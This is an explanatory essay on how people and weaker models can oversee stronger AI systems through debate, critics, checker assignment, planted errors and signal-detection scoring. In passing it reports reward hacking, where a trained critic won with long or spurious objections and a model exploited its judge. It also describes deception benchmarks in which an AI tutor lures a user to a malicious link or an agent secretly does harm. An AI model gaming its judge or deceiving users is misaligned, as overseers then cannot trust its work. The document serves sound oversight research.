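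Hiding a text creates artificial ignorance. An overseer of a very capable AI may have all the relevant documents and still be unable to tell whether the answer is right. Kenton and colleagues also tested this case. They used nine sets of questions, drew 128 questions from each, and always offered the judge two answers. Three sets had a hidden article, and five gave the judge and the debaters the same material: school mathematics (GSM8K), logic (PrOntoQA), exam questions (MMLU), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) and graduate-level science (GPQA). The ninth combined text with images.

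Debate led to more accurate verdicts than consultancy throughout, but consultancy is easy to beat because the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time. Comparing debate with the judge answering alone is more informative because it shows whether the debate helped at all. The table shows this comparison for the four judges, all of which judged debates between two copies of Gemini Pro 1.5.

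| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, article hidden | Debate compared with answering alone, nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (the weakest) | no better | worse |
| GPT-3.5 | better | better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | better | no significant difference |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 (same model as the debaters) | better | worse |

On the image questions, debate made no significant difference.

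If the hypothesis about procedure and recall is right, debate should help more with mathematics and logic, where a judge can rework a disputed step, than with MMLU and TruthfulQA, where the dispute is often about a fact. These results cannot settle whether it does, because the significance tests pool all five sets. Each set also has only 128 questions, which gives an accuracy of 70% a margin of error of about eight points either way, so only a large difference between mathematics and factual questions would have been detectable.

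The researchers used GPQA both with and without an article, an expert's explanation of the right answer that only the debaters could read. Adding the article changed what the debaters knew but not what the judge knew. A difference between the two versions would therefore show how much debate gains from better-informed debaters, but not whether the judge lacked a fact or the ability to reason.

The researchers also read 24 debates that the strongest judge had got wrong, 12 about logic and 12 from TruthfulQA. The logic questions gave a list of statements, such as "Fae is a cat", and asked what followed from them, so the judge needed no other information. Even so, 11 of the 12 mistakes were logical errors by the judge. The losing debater had often pointed out the real flaw, but the judge had failed to use that information. On TruthfulQA, six of the 12 mistakes involved an ambiguous question,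 and only one required outside information to resolve.

This is evidence against the idea that judges go wrong mainly because they lack facts. It is limited because the judge was a large language model that already had many of the facts, and because the researchers chose equal numbers of mistakes from each set, which hides where mistakes were more common. But a judge can be given a checkable claim and a correct objection to it and still get the answer wrong.

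In one variation, the AI could choose which answer to defend, as it would in ordinary use. In consultancy, judges believed the AI about equally often whether its choice was right or wrong. In debate, judges accepted far fewer of the wrong choices but also rejected somewhat more of the right ones. Reducing false acceptances usually increases false rejections, and here the benefit seems to have outweighed the harm.

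*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on harder questions, taken from GPQA and two other expert-level sets. It used only the 620 questions on which two strong models disagreed and one of them was right. Two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, acted as judges. The table gives averages over all conditions.

| What the judge received | Judge's accuracy |
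|---|---|
| The question alone | 19.6% |
| A debate between the two models | 49.2% |
| Independent arguments from each model | 57.0% |
| A discussion in which either model could change its mind | 62.1% |

Nearly all of the apparent 30-point gain in accuracy from debate came from judges learning which two answers were in contention. Someone who picked one of the two at random would be right half the time. The debates therefore gave these judges no useful help in choosing between the two, and independent arguments worked better.

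Collaborative discussion did best, but it is hard to call it oversight by the judge, because the two models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases and GPT-4o-mini then accepted their shared answer in 605 of 607. The result mostly reflects how often the models' discussion led them to the right answer. A judge who ignored the arguments and always sided with the stronger model in each pair would have scored 64.6%, higher than any of these methods. As Goldman suggested, a track record can be more useful to a novice than the experts' arguments. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the models are trying to be truthful, which an overseer may not be able to assume.

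### Code and logic puzzles

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, published in May 2026, offers an explanation for such mixed results. The experiments used tasks whose solutions software could check. There were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require working out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. A strong model proposed a solution. A critic, another copy of the same model, then decided whether it agreed and explained why. A weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the judge heard only the proposer defending its solution. No model had to defend an answer it had assessed as wrong, which makes this a fairer comparison than ordinary consultancy.

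The researchers scored the judges with a measure called macro-F1. For wrong solutions, the F1 score is

2 × errors caught / (2 × errors caught + errors missed + false alarms).

Macro-F1 averages this with the equivalent score for right solutions. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers with 100 errors, the overseer who approves everything scores 0.47, and the careful overseer who catches half the errors scores 0.67. Macro-F1 therefore penalises blanket approval, as do the balanced rates used earlier.

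The table shows how many points (hundredths) the critic added and how often judges worked through the problem themselves. The second figure comes from a review of transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Judge checked, without a critic | Judge checked, with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
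| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

The gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt, and the researchers consider this the safer estimate. In the three pairings that improved, false acceptance fell by 7 to 10 percentage points and false alarms hardly changed.

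In these three pairings, the critic was better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge was when it saw only the solution, and the judge treated the criticism as a claim to check. For example, a useful critic might give an input on which the program fails, and the judge could then trace the program on that input. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often just summarised the criticism.

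The judges that improved ended up within three points of their critics' scores. A judge that blindly copied its critic would also get the critic's score, so the scores alone cannot show that checking mattered. The evidence for checking comes from the transcripts, and the researchers reviewed only a sample of those for the programming tasks.

Five pairings are also too few to separate the two conditions, since each pairing met both or neither. The three successful pairings were the most capable ones, and both failures were on code, so general ability or the type of task could explain part of the pattern. The researchers present their conditions as a hypothesis for other experiments to test.

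Nearly all of the gain came from the critic's first statement. When the researchers removed the later rebuttals, the successful judges gave the same verdict in 94–99% of cases. A second independent defence of the solution did not close the gap on code, so extra computing power alone does not explain the benefit. For a one-off review, a single criticism from another model may be enough.

### Debate as training for mathematics

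Debate is harder to keep reliable when a developer uses it for training, because the debaters then learn to do whatever wins. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested debate training on competition-style mathematics, using RLAIF, in which a language model replaces the human raters of RLHF. The researchers trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash to convince a weaker judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, that its solutions were right. In the debate version, the same model also learned to write criticisms, and it received a higher reward as a critic when the judge rejected the solution.

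Without a critic, the model soon learned to exploit the judge, and its rewards kept rising while its solutions became less accurate. With a critic, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth held roughly steady for much longer, and the model's accuracy stayed near its peak. That peak was only slightly higher with a critic (74.7%) than without one (72.6%). Training with an automatic answer checker reached 77.3%. In practice, the stability matters more than the higher peak, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has started to fall.

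The result depended on limiting the length of the criticisms. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms until it won almost every time, whether or not the solution was right. The judge seems to have favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this, but it also excluded explanations that might have helped. Kenton and colleagues think that training by debate will probably produce critics that exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They note that in a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, accuracy rose while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

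Mathematical objections are among the easiest claims to check, and the judge could solve about two-thirds of these problems itself. Yet it accepted bad objections when they were long enough. No people took part, so it is unknown whether human judges would make the same mistake.

### Unfamiliar facts with no way to look them up

The most direct test of claims that depend on recall came in October 2026. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports five experiments, with 507 people in total, on claims about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. In one example, people had to decide whether a computer called Frontier became the first public exascale machine in 2022 or the first public petascale one, which would be a thousand times slower. Someone who has never heard of Frontier cannot work out the answer.

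Participants chose one of two statements, read three rounds of debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, then chose again. They could not consult outside sources. In the consultancy experiment, they instead questioned a single copy that defended one of the statements. In two of the debate experiments, participants later discussed the question in a group, but they gave their second answer before that discussion, so their answers can be pooled with those of people who judged alone.

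| Experiment | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, judging alone | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, before a discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, before a discussion with two AIs | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |
| All three debate experiments combined | 324 | 48.5% | 58.6% |

The main result is a rise in correct answers from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is statistically significant (p = 0.028). The rise looks larger than it is because this group happened to start well below the 50% expected from guessing. Of the 92 people, 53 were right afterwards, only seven more than guessing would give, and that gap could easily be luck. The changes of mind are more telling, since 19 people switched from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. If 23 people picked at random had switched, only about 13 or 14 would have moved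 from wrong to right.

In the combined figures, people chose the true statement 58.6% of the time after a debate, with a margin of error of about five points, so they did better than chance. Consultancy did not improve accuracy, but it raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100, more than debate did.

Some judges who knew nothing about the subject may still have recognised a fact that they would not have recalled unprompted. One debate concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. One debater argued that Concorde had entered commercial service in 1976, and the other argued that no reliable supersonic aircraft had existed. Anyone who remembered Concorde could settle that dispute at once, though they could not have answered the policy question unaided.

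Other judges may have noticed which side gave details. On all ten topics, the development had happened, so the debater defending the truth could name aircraft, missions and dates, while the opponent had to deny them or explain them away. Judges who simply favoured concrete detail would have done well. That habit would fail against an AI that invents details, or on a topic where the truth is that nothing happened. An experiment in which the development had happened on only half the topics could show how much of the gain depended on this habit.

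Voting improved the results further. The researchers formed 72 groups of three after the fact, from people who had read the same debate, and weighted each vote by the voter's confidence. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Simple majorities reached 62.5%, a difference of only two groups. Probability explains most of this. If three people are each right 58.6% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right with probability

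0.586³ + 3 × 0.586² × 0.414 ≈ 0.63.

An overseer can therefore gain a few points by asking three people instead of one, if they do not confer first. Discussing the debate afterwards added nothing significant in either experiment.

AI judges did not benefit in the same way. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The larger models already knew most of these facts, so they had less to learn. Experiments with AI judges can therefore be a poor guide to how people would judge unfamiliar facts.

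### Claims on which people already have opinions

People often come to a claim with firm beliefs about it. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and could draw on reference sources. Over 448 debate sessions, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. Over another 448 sessions with a consultant, it changed little, from 61.4% to 60.0%.

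The average for consultancy hides how often people accepted wrong answers. In the detailed figures, people ended up agreeing with the consultant in 84% of sessions when it was right and in 63% when it was wrong. About half of those who started with the right answer gave it up when the consultant argued against it. Debate misled people less often. Among those with mainstream views, people switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies.

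Judges with mainstream views were much more accurate with debate than with consultancy (71.1% compared with 55.9%). Sceptics were 69.0% accurate with debate and 64.3% with consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.2). But sceptics improved during a debate about as much as the other judges did, so there is no sign that their beliefs kept them from benefiting.

These judges did better than those who faced unfamiliar science, but the comparison is loose because they had lived through the pandemic, were right more often at the start, and could question the debaters, who had sources to cite. Recchia and colleagues found that arguments for both answers helped people most when the model was wrong, which also suggests that hearing the case against an AI's answer helps protect people when that answer is wrong.

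### Whether the gap between critic and judge explains the results

These experiments suggest an alternative to the hypothesis about procedure and recall, which is that debate may help when the debaters know or understand more than the judge, whatever the kind of question. This would explain why debates about a hidden story helped, since only the debaters had read it. It would also explain why Gemini Pro 1.5 gained nothing from debates between copies of itself when nothing was hidden from it, why two critics did not help on code, and why people learned something about exascale computers while models that already knew about them mostly did not.

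The gains on unfamiliar facts are also direct evidence against a strict form of the hypothesis. If it were true, people with no source, and mostly no knowledge of the subject, could not have told which debater was right. They did only slightly better than chance, and some may have recognised a fact or benefited from the way the researchers built the claims. But the effect is real, so judges are not entirely helpless on recall-dependent claims.

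A gap in ability between the debaters and the judge is not enough, however. The judge also needs some way to tell a good objection from a bad one. The weakest judges often learned nothing from a debate, even though they had the most to learn. Gemma 7B did worse with a debate than without one when nothing was hidden, and Gemma-3-4B lost 25 points on facts that it had often got right unaided. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, the small judges answered only a fifth of the questions correctly alone, and after a debate between much stronger models they chose between the two answers no better than chance.

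The distinction between procedure and recall helps explain what that something is. A verified quotation, or an input that makes a program fail, gives the judge a step to carry out, but an unsupported statement that a rule exists does not. Jain and colleagues' raters, for example, benefited from a fact-checker's selected quotations but not from its opposing arguments. The fact-checker knew the same amount in both cases, so a gap in knowledge cannot explain why the quotations worked better.

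But a judge who can check an objection may still not check it. The model gpt-oss-20B worked through most programming problems when it had no critic, but in most cases stopped doing so once it had one. The logic judge could see every statement and still made mistakes. These judges lacked diligence or skill, so better evidence might not have helped.

Most plausibly, the gap determines how much a judge could learn from a debate, while how much the judge does learn depends on checkable evidence and the judge's willingness and skill to check it. No experiment has yet varied the gap and the checkable evidence separately with human judges. An experiment could do this by giving all judges the same critic's objections to the same answers. Half would see only the objection, and the other half would also see a quotation or worked example they could test. If only the gap matters, both halves should catch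 equally many errors. If checkable evidence also matters, the judges who have it should catch more errors and be less likely to believe the critic when it is wrong.

Until someone runs that experiment, an overseer who uses an AI critic has good reason to ask it for evidence she can check. In the dispute over the appeal, the administrator should ask the second AI for the 14-day rule's number and exact wording, and the first for any words that limit its scope. If she can find both passages in the rules, she no longer has to decide which AI sounds more convincing. If neither AI can point her to a passage, she still knows from the debate which question to ask a lawyer.

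## Assigning claims to checkers and auditing their work

Once the administrator in the law office has sorted the AI's claims by what would disprove each one, she can give each claim to the cheapest checker able to test it. She may need a lawyer to find out whether a special rule shortens the time limit, but she doesn't need one to count days on a calendar.

| Claim | Checker | Reason |
|---|---|---|
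| If 4 March is day 1, day 30 is 2 April. | A program | Someone can state the rule exactly. |
| Service took place on 3 March. | The administrator, with written instructions | Any careful reader can find the date in the file. |
| The limit is 30 days, and the count starts on the day after service. | The administrator, with a legal database | A court rule settles it, and she knows what to search for. |
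| The named case exists. | The administrator, with a legal database | A complete collection of cases settles it. |
| The case confirms the limit. | A lawyer | Someone has to understand the judgment. |
| No exception applies. | A lawyer | Someone has to know which exceptions to look for. |

A program applies the same rule to every item. In the router experiment, a short program caught the faulty records that two AI models had accepted. But a deadline program that wrongly counts the day of service as day 1 will give the wrong deadline every time.

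A lay reviewer with written instructions can cope with untidy documents and may notice something nobody planned for, such as a second proof of service behind the first. The office should write down which document to open, what to compare and which result means rejecting the claim. In several experiments, people accepted errors they could have found, so reviewers should also record what they saw and on which page.

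A reviewer with search can test facts that have an independent source. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gave an AI reviewer drafts that each contained one wrong figure, such as one from another company or an out-of-date period. The reviewer caught none of the errors without lookups, 32% with one lookup, 48% with three and all with nine. Each condition had only 25 drafts and no people took part, but the result fits the hypothesis for claims that depend on recall.

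The experiment also shows how to decide whether a check is worth the time. It counted a lookup as three minutes and an undetected error as ten lost hours. Checking a whole draft took 27 minutes, so it saved time overall if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of drafts contained an error. Missing an appeal usually does far more harm than losing ten hours, so checking a deadline is worthwhile even if errors are much rarer.

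Experts are scarce, so the office should save them for claims that require interpreting a source or knowing what to search for.

When no suitable checker is available in time, the office can withhold the claim by removing it from the answer and not acting on it. It can also pass the claim on labeled as unchecked, but warnings did little to protect the raters in Jain and colleagues' study.

When a checker can't verify a claim, it is often best to limit what depends on it. If the administrator files the appeal within a few days of service, it hardly matters whether the deadline is 30 days or 14. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) adds that an organisation whose usual checker fails can delay decisions, suspend the service or accept more false alarms. In RLHF, a developer could let raters answer "cannot tell" and leave those claims out of the reward.

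### Lay reviewers on nine sets of questions

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested what lay people can contribute across many kinds of task. The study used 1,886 items from nine sources and collected answers from 420 people, recruited from a pool with experience of evaluating AI. Participants could use the web and other AI tools on every task but could not rely on AI alone. For comparison, the researchers had GPT-5-mini answer each item 20 times and used its most common answer.

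The table gives accuracy on the part of the data that the researchers held back for testing.

| Source | Task | People (majority vote) | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA Verified | Short factual questions | 81.7% | 98.3% |
| FACTS Search | Factual questions that need a search | 69.4% | 86.7% |
| QuALITY | Questions about long texts | 61.1% | 80.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 44.3% | 68.2% |
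| BIG-Bench | Mostly logic and other reasoning puzzles | 29.7% | 61.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard expert questions | 12.5% | 19.3% |
| Hidden Agenda | Is an AI tutor manipulating its user? | 83.3% | 81.7% |
| Web of Lies | Is an assistant promoting a falsehood? | 73.3% | 81.7% |
| SHADE-Arena | Is an agent secretly doing something harmful? | 42.2% | 57.8% |

The researchers left SimpleQA out of the later experiments because the model had almost no errors to correct. On the other eight sources, people scored 49.9% by majority vote and the model 68.9%.

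In these results, lay people did well on facts and badly on reasoning. A simple form of the distinction would predict the opposite, because people can work through a puzzle but cannot work out a date by reasoning alone. The good scores on facts are easy to explain, since a search engine lets people check many facts by procedure. The poor score on BIG-Bench is harder to reconcile with the distinction. Most of the puzzles contain all the information needed to solve them, so people probably lacked skill, patience or time (the researchers encouraged them to finish each item within ten minutes).

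A fair test of the hypothesis has to classify claims as checkable or not before anyone tries to check them. Otherwise, any failure can be explained by saying that the claim was not checkable, as one could say of the puzzles for these people in ten minutes, and no result could show the hypothesis to be wrong.

Difficulty predicts these scores better than the contrast between facts and reasoning. The sources hardest for the model were mostly the hardest for people too, with a rank correlation of about 0.89. This is only indirect evidence about oversight, because participants answered questions themselves instead of checking an AI's answers, and checking a solution can be easier than finding one. Some BIG-Bench items were also matters of taste, such as how funny a cartoon caption was.

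### Assigning items by the AI's confidence

Xu and colleagues tried several versions of Jain and colleagues' method, which sends people only the items on which the AI has low confidence. The best version raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, or about four more correct answers out of 952. The study was much too small to show whether a gain of that size was more than chance.

People were right and the model wrong on 85 items, so choosing the better answer every time could have raised accuracy to 77.8%. But the system sent only nine of those items to people, because the model was fairly confident about most of the others. On the three deception tasks, the model's confidence did not indicate whether it was right. Even the best confidence threshold, chosen with hindsight, would have reached only 69.5%.

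The kind of check an item required was more informative. On FACTS Search, the 12 items on which people beat the model each needed only one easily searched fact, such as the oldest film Catherine Deneuve produced. The model did better when a question linked several facts. On Hidden Agenda, people noticed attempts to coax out personal information, while the model noticed suspicious links. These patterns support assigning claims by the check they need, but the researchers saw them only after the fact, and nobody has tested a system that uses them.

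### Help from the AI on its least confident answers

Xu and colleagues also tried to help people with the items the model was least confident about. One method showed them the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On 122 test items, the average person's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%.

Most of the improvement came on items the model got right, where accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On items it got wrong, accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could be due to chance. When the model was wrong, people adopted a suggestion 61% of the time. The two accuracy gains differ by 12 points, with a margin of error of about 14, so this evidence of over-reliance is suggestive at best.

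In the other method, subtask delegation, the model split each question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about, left the rest to people and combined the results. The table shows how many items people got right by majority vote.

| Source | Items | Right without help | Right with delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search | 20 | 9 | 11 |
| QuALITY | 16 | 6 | 10 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11 | 0 | 2 |
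| BIG-Bench | 46 | 13 | 12 |
| GPQA Diamond | 12 | 6 | 1 |
| The three deception tasks | 17 | 9 | 0 |

These subsets are tiny, and several of the differences are only one or two items. The FACTS Search result is still the most encouraging for human oversight. People answered almost half of the smaller questions there, and the combined answers were more accurate than the model alone, which got six of the 20 right. On QuALITY, people answered almost none of the smaller questions and the result only matched the model's own accuracy, so we can learn little about people from the gain.

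Delegation failed on GPQA mostly because the questions required combining several pieces of expert knowledge. Sometimes the model was confident about every smaller question, so none went to a person, and the final answer was still wrong.

The deception tasks failed for a different reason. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get its user to click a malicious link. The model split the review of this conversation into ten questions about gardening, the topic of the lesson, and none covered whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. A reviewer could have answered all ten correctly and still missed the deception. Anyone who splits a review into smaller questions should therefore include the main question among them.

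### Specialists who can only rule an answer out

Some questions span so many fields that no single expert can answer them. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, a paper for the 2026 ICLR conference, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) suggest asking specialists only about their own fields. A cardiologist who cannot diagnose a patient may still know that the illness is not cardiovascular.

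In this method, each question has K possible answers, and each answer falls within one specialist's field. The organiser picks a specialist at random and asks whether the right answer is the one in their field. A "yes" identifies the right answer, and a "no" rules out one wrong answer.

The "no" replies are enough to estimate how often an AI is right. A right answer never matches the option that the specialist ruled out, while a wrong answer matches it with probability 1/(K − 1). If q is the share of the AI's answers that avoid the ruled-out option, its estimated accuracy is

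(K − 1)q − (K − 2).

Suppose there are four options and the AI chooses the ruled-out one on 15 of 300 questions. Then q is 0.95, and the estimate is 3 × 0.95 − 2 = 85%.

A "no" contains less information than a right answer, so the organiser needs 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many replies for the same precision, where K is the number of options and A is the AI's accuracy. That is about 3.4 times as many in this example, but 71 times as many for an AI that is right 20% of the time on questions with 16 options. The calculation also magnifies specialists' mistakes. With four options, each percentage point of answers that specialists wrongly rule out lowers the estimate by three points.

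Yin and colleagues found that combining some right answers with many "no" replies gave estimates within one percentage point of the reference accuracy on medical exam questions. But they generated the replies from answer keys instead of asking specialists, who might disagree about where their fields end. The method also needs questions with a fixed list of options.

The formula estimates an AI's average accuracy but does not identify its wrong answers. An overseer who wants to check one diagnosis should choose the specialist deliberately. If the AI has diagnosed heart disease, only the cardiologist can rule it out, and a random choice among four specialists would pick the cardiologist only a quarter of the time.

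### Planting errors to test reviewers

An organisation can test whether a reviewer can do the assigned checks by planting known mistakes, called seeded errors, in work it has already verified. Lavinda (2026), in *Known Good, Known Bad*, recommends pairing each verified case with a copy in which exactly one fact is different. The altered copy shows whether the reviewer catches the error, and the original shows whether they raise false alarms. With human reviewers, a different person should see each version.

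The errors planted to audit checkers should include wrong calculations, wrong facts and missing information. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions. For example, Litvak had deleted one paper's statement that the researchers had reported every measure they took.

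The errors should also range from obvious to subtle. Litvak's first set of errors was so easy to spot that the AI reviewers quickly caught nearly all of them. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors of varying severity in astrophysics and machine-learning papers, and almost every system caught more of the blatant ones.

Counting only the errors that reviewers catch rewards them for objecting to everything. The 11 systems in Litvak's main comparison made about 3,600 comments on the ten papers, and nobody checked how many were justified. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested its AI checker in two ways. People judged whether each of 316 alleged mistakes in published papers was real, and 90 planted mistakes showed how many the checker missed.

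A test full of errors may make a reviewer look better than they are in daily work. The AI reviewer in *Counting the Bandages* checked more when the researchers told it that errors were more common, and people may do the same. Mixing a few seeded errors into ordinary work over several months is probably safer, as long as someone removes them before the work leaves the office.

Gan and Gan point out that seeded errors measure how well reviewers detect the kinds of error that someone thought to plant. If the planted errors are all wrong dates, for example, a good score doesn't show whether the reviewer would catch an invented case.

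### Scoring misses and false alarms

The auditor should record two rates for each kind of claim. The hit rate is the share of seeded errors that the reviewer catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct claims that the reviewer flags. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology, combines them into a single measure of how well someone can tell errors from correct claims:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

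The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A reviewer who flags errors and correct claims equally often has a d' of 0, so d', like the balanced score v_bal, gives no credit for accepting or rejecting everything.

Suppose the law office tests the administrator without a legal database. It plants 50 calculation errors and 50 factual errors among correct claims of both kinds. She wrongly flags 10% of the correct claims of each kind.

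| Errors | Caught | Hit rate | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 40 of 50 | 80% | 0.84 + 1.28 ≈ 2.1 |
| Factual | 15 of 50 | 30% | −0.52 + 1.28 ≈ 0.8 |
| Both together | 55 of 100 | 55% | 0.13 + 1.28 ≈ 1.4 |

The combined hit rate of 55% doesn't show that the reviewer is good at catching calculation errors and poor at catching factual ones. The rate also depends on how many errors of each kind the office planted. If nine in ten of the AI's real errors are factual, she will catch only about 35% of all its errors.

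d' is useful because it separates her ability from her strictness. If the office told her to flag anything doubtful, she might catch 59% of the factual errors instead of 30%. But with the same d', she would also flag 30% of the correct claims, so she would be no better at telling the two apart.

With 100 correct claims of each kind, both d' values have a standard error of about 0.26, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between them. The formula assumes that errors and correct claims produce bell curves of equal width. It also gives no finite score to a checker who catches every error, so that checker would need a harder or longer test.

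### Testing people with and without their tools

Gan and Gan show how to work out the d' that a reviewer needs. An organisation first chooses the share of errors it wants to catch and the false-alarm rate it will tolerate. The requirement is then

d' = z(share to catch) + z(1 − false-alarm rate).

To catch 90% of errors while wrongly flagging only 10% of correct claims, a reviewer needs a sensitivity (d′) of 1.28 + 1.28, or about 2.6. The administrator's sensitivity is a little below that for calculations and far below it for facts.

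The office can repeat the test with fresh errors, this time giving her the database. Suppose she now catches 45 of 50 factual errors, still with 10% false alarms. Her d' rises to 2.6, which meets the requirement. If the database and her own knowledge provide independent evidence, their squared d' values add. Her knowledge accounts for about 0.6 of the total of 6.6, and the database accounts for 6.0.

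The test without the database shows what would happen if the subscription lapsed. To keep catching 90% of factual errors with a d' of about 0.8, she would have to flag about 70% of the correct claims too. The office would do better to send all these claims to a lawyer or delay the decisions that depend on them.

A reviewer's unaided skill may also decline while a tool works well. Gan and Gan simulated an organisation that caught 99.3% of errors with a very good automatic checker but had stopped practising without it. When the checker first failed, the organisation caught only 21.5%. These figures come from a model, but Gan and Gan also cite a colonoscopy study with a similar pattern. After hospitals introduced AI assistance, the share of unassisted examinations in which doctors found precancerous growths fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Loss of skill could explain the drop, but so could differences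 in patients or effort.

They suggest regular tests without the tool, like those American nuclear regulators require of reactor operators. To keep an active licence, the operators must also work a minimum number of shifts each quarter.

If the tool gives verdicts of its own, the office should also test the tool alone. In Gan and Gan's model, the squared d' of a person using the tool equals the person's squared d' plus the tool's squared d'. A result below that sum may mean that the person and the tool miss the same errors, or that the person follows the tool.

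### Why reviewers should name the flaw

A reviewer can reject a wrong answer by luck or for a bad reason. Suppose the 2 April deadline is wrong because the count should have started a day earlier, but the administrator rejects it because she doubts that the named case exists. Once someone confirms that the case is real, the wrong deadline goes back into the file, yet her rejection would count as a success in a score based only on rejections.

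*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides material for a stricter test. Four of its five datasets contain long solutions in medicine, science, mathematics and Python programming, and the fifth contains long solutions in law, surgery and Lojban. Experts confirmed the correct solutions and recorded the error in most of the wrong ones. Some errors arose naturally in models' answers, and experts or models added others on purpose. The datasets are public and AI models may have trained on them, so an organisation that tests AI reviewers should also write new errors.

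The researchers tested whether several 2025 models could tell right solutions from wrong ones and then identify the error. On the graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at the first task but worse at the second. It could often tell that a solution was wrong but not explain why.

Experts found it hard to name the flaw too. On wrong answers to medical exam questions, a single clinician identified the recorded error 34% of the time, compared with 80% for the best model. In the hardest set, arguments about computer programs reached the right verdict for the wrong reasons. Human experts identified 26% of those errors, and the best model identified 40%. An organisation that assigns a claim to an expert therefore has to test the expert as well.

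Some of these low scores may reflect disagreement about how to describe an error. In a separate check, the researchers gave the model o3 both the correct and the flawed versions of the science solutions, and its description of the first error matched the expert's only 79% of the time. An auditor should therefore accept any description that would lead someone to the mistake. The auditor should also report d' and the share of errors the reviewer describes correctly as separate figures, because d' measures only decisions to flag or accept.

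A reviewer who identifies an error may still fail to fix it. In Lavinda's pilot, ChatGPT eventually noticed a mistake in the units of a chemistry calculation, but carried a conclusion from the faulty version into its corrected one. If reviewers also correct the AI's work, someone has to check their corrections.
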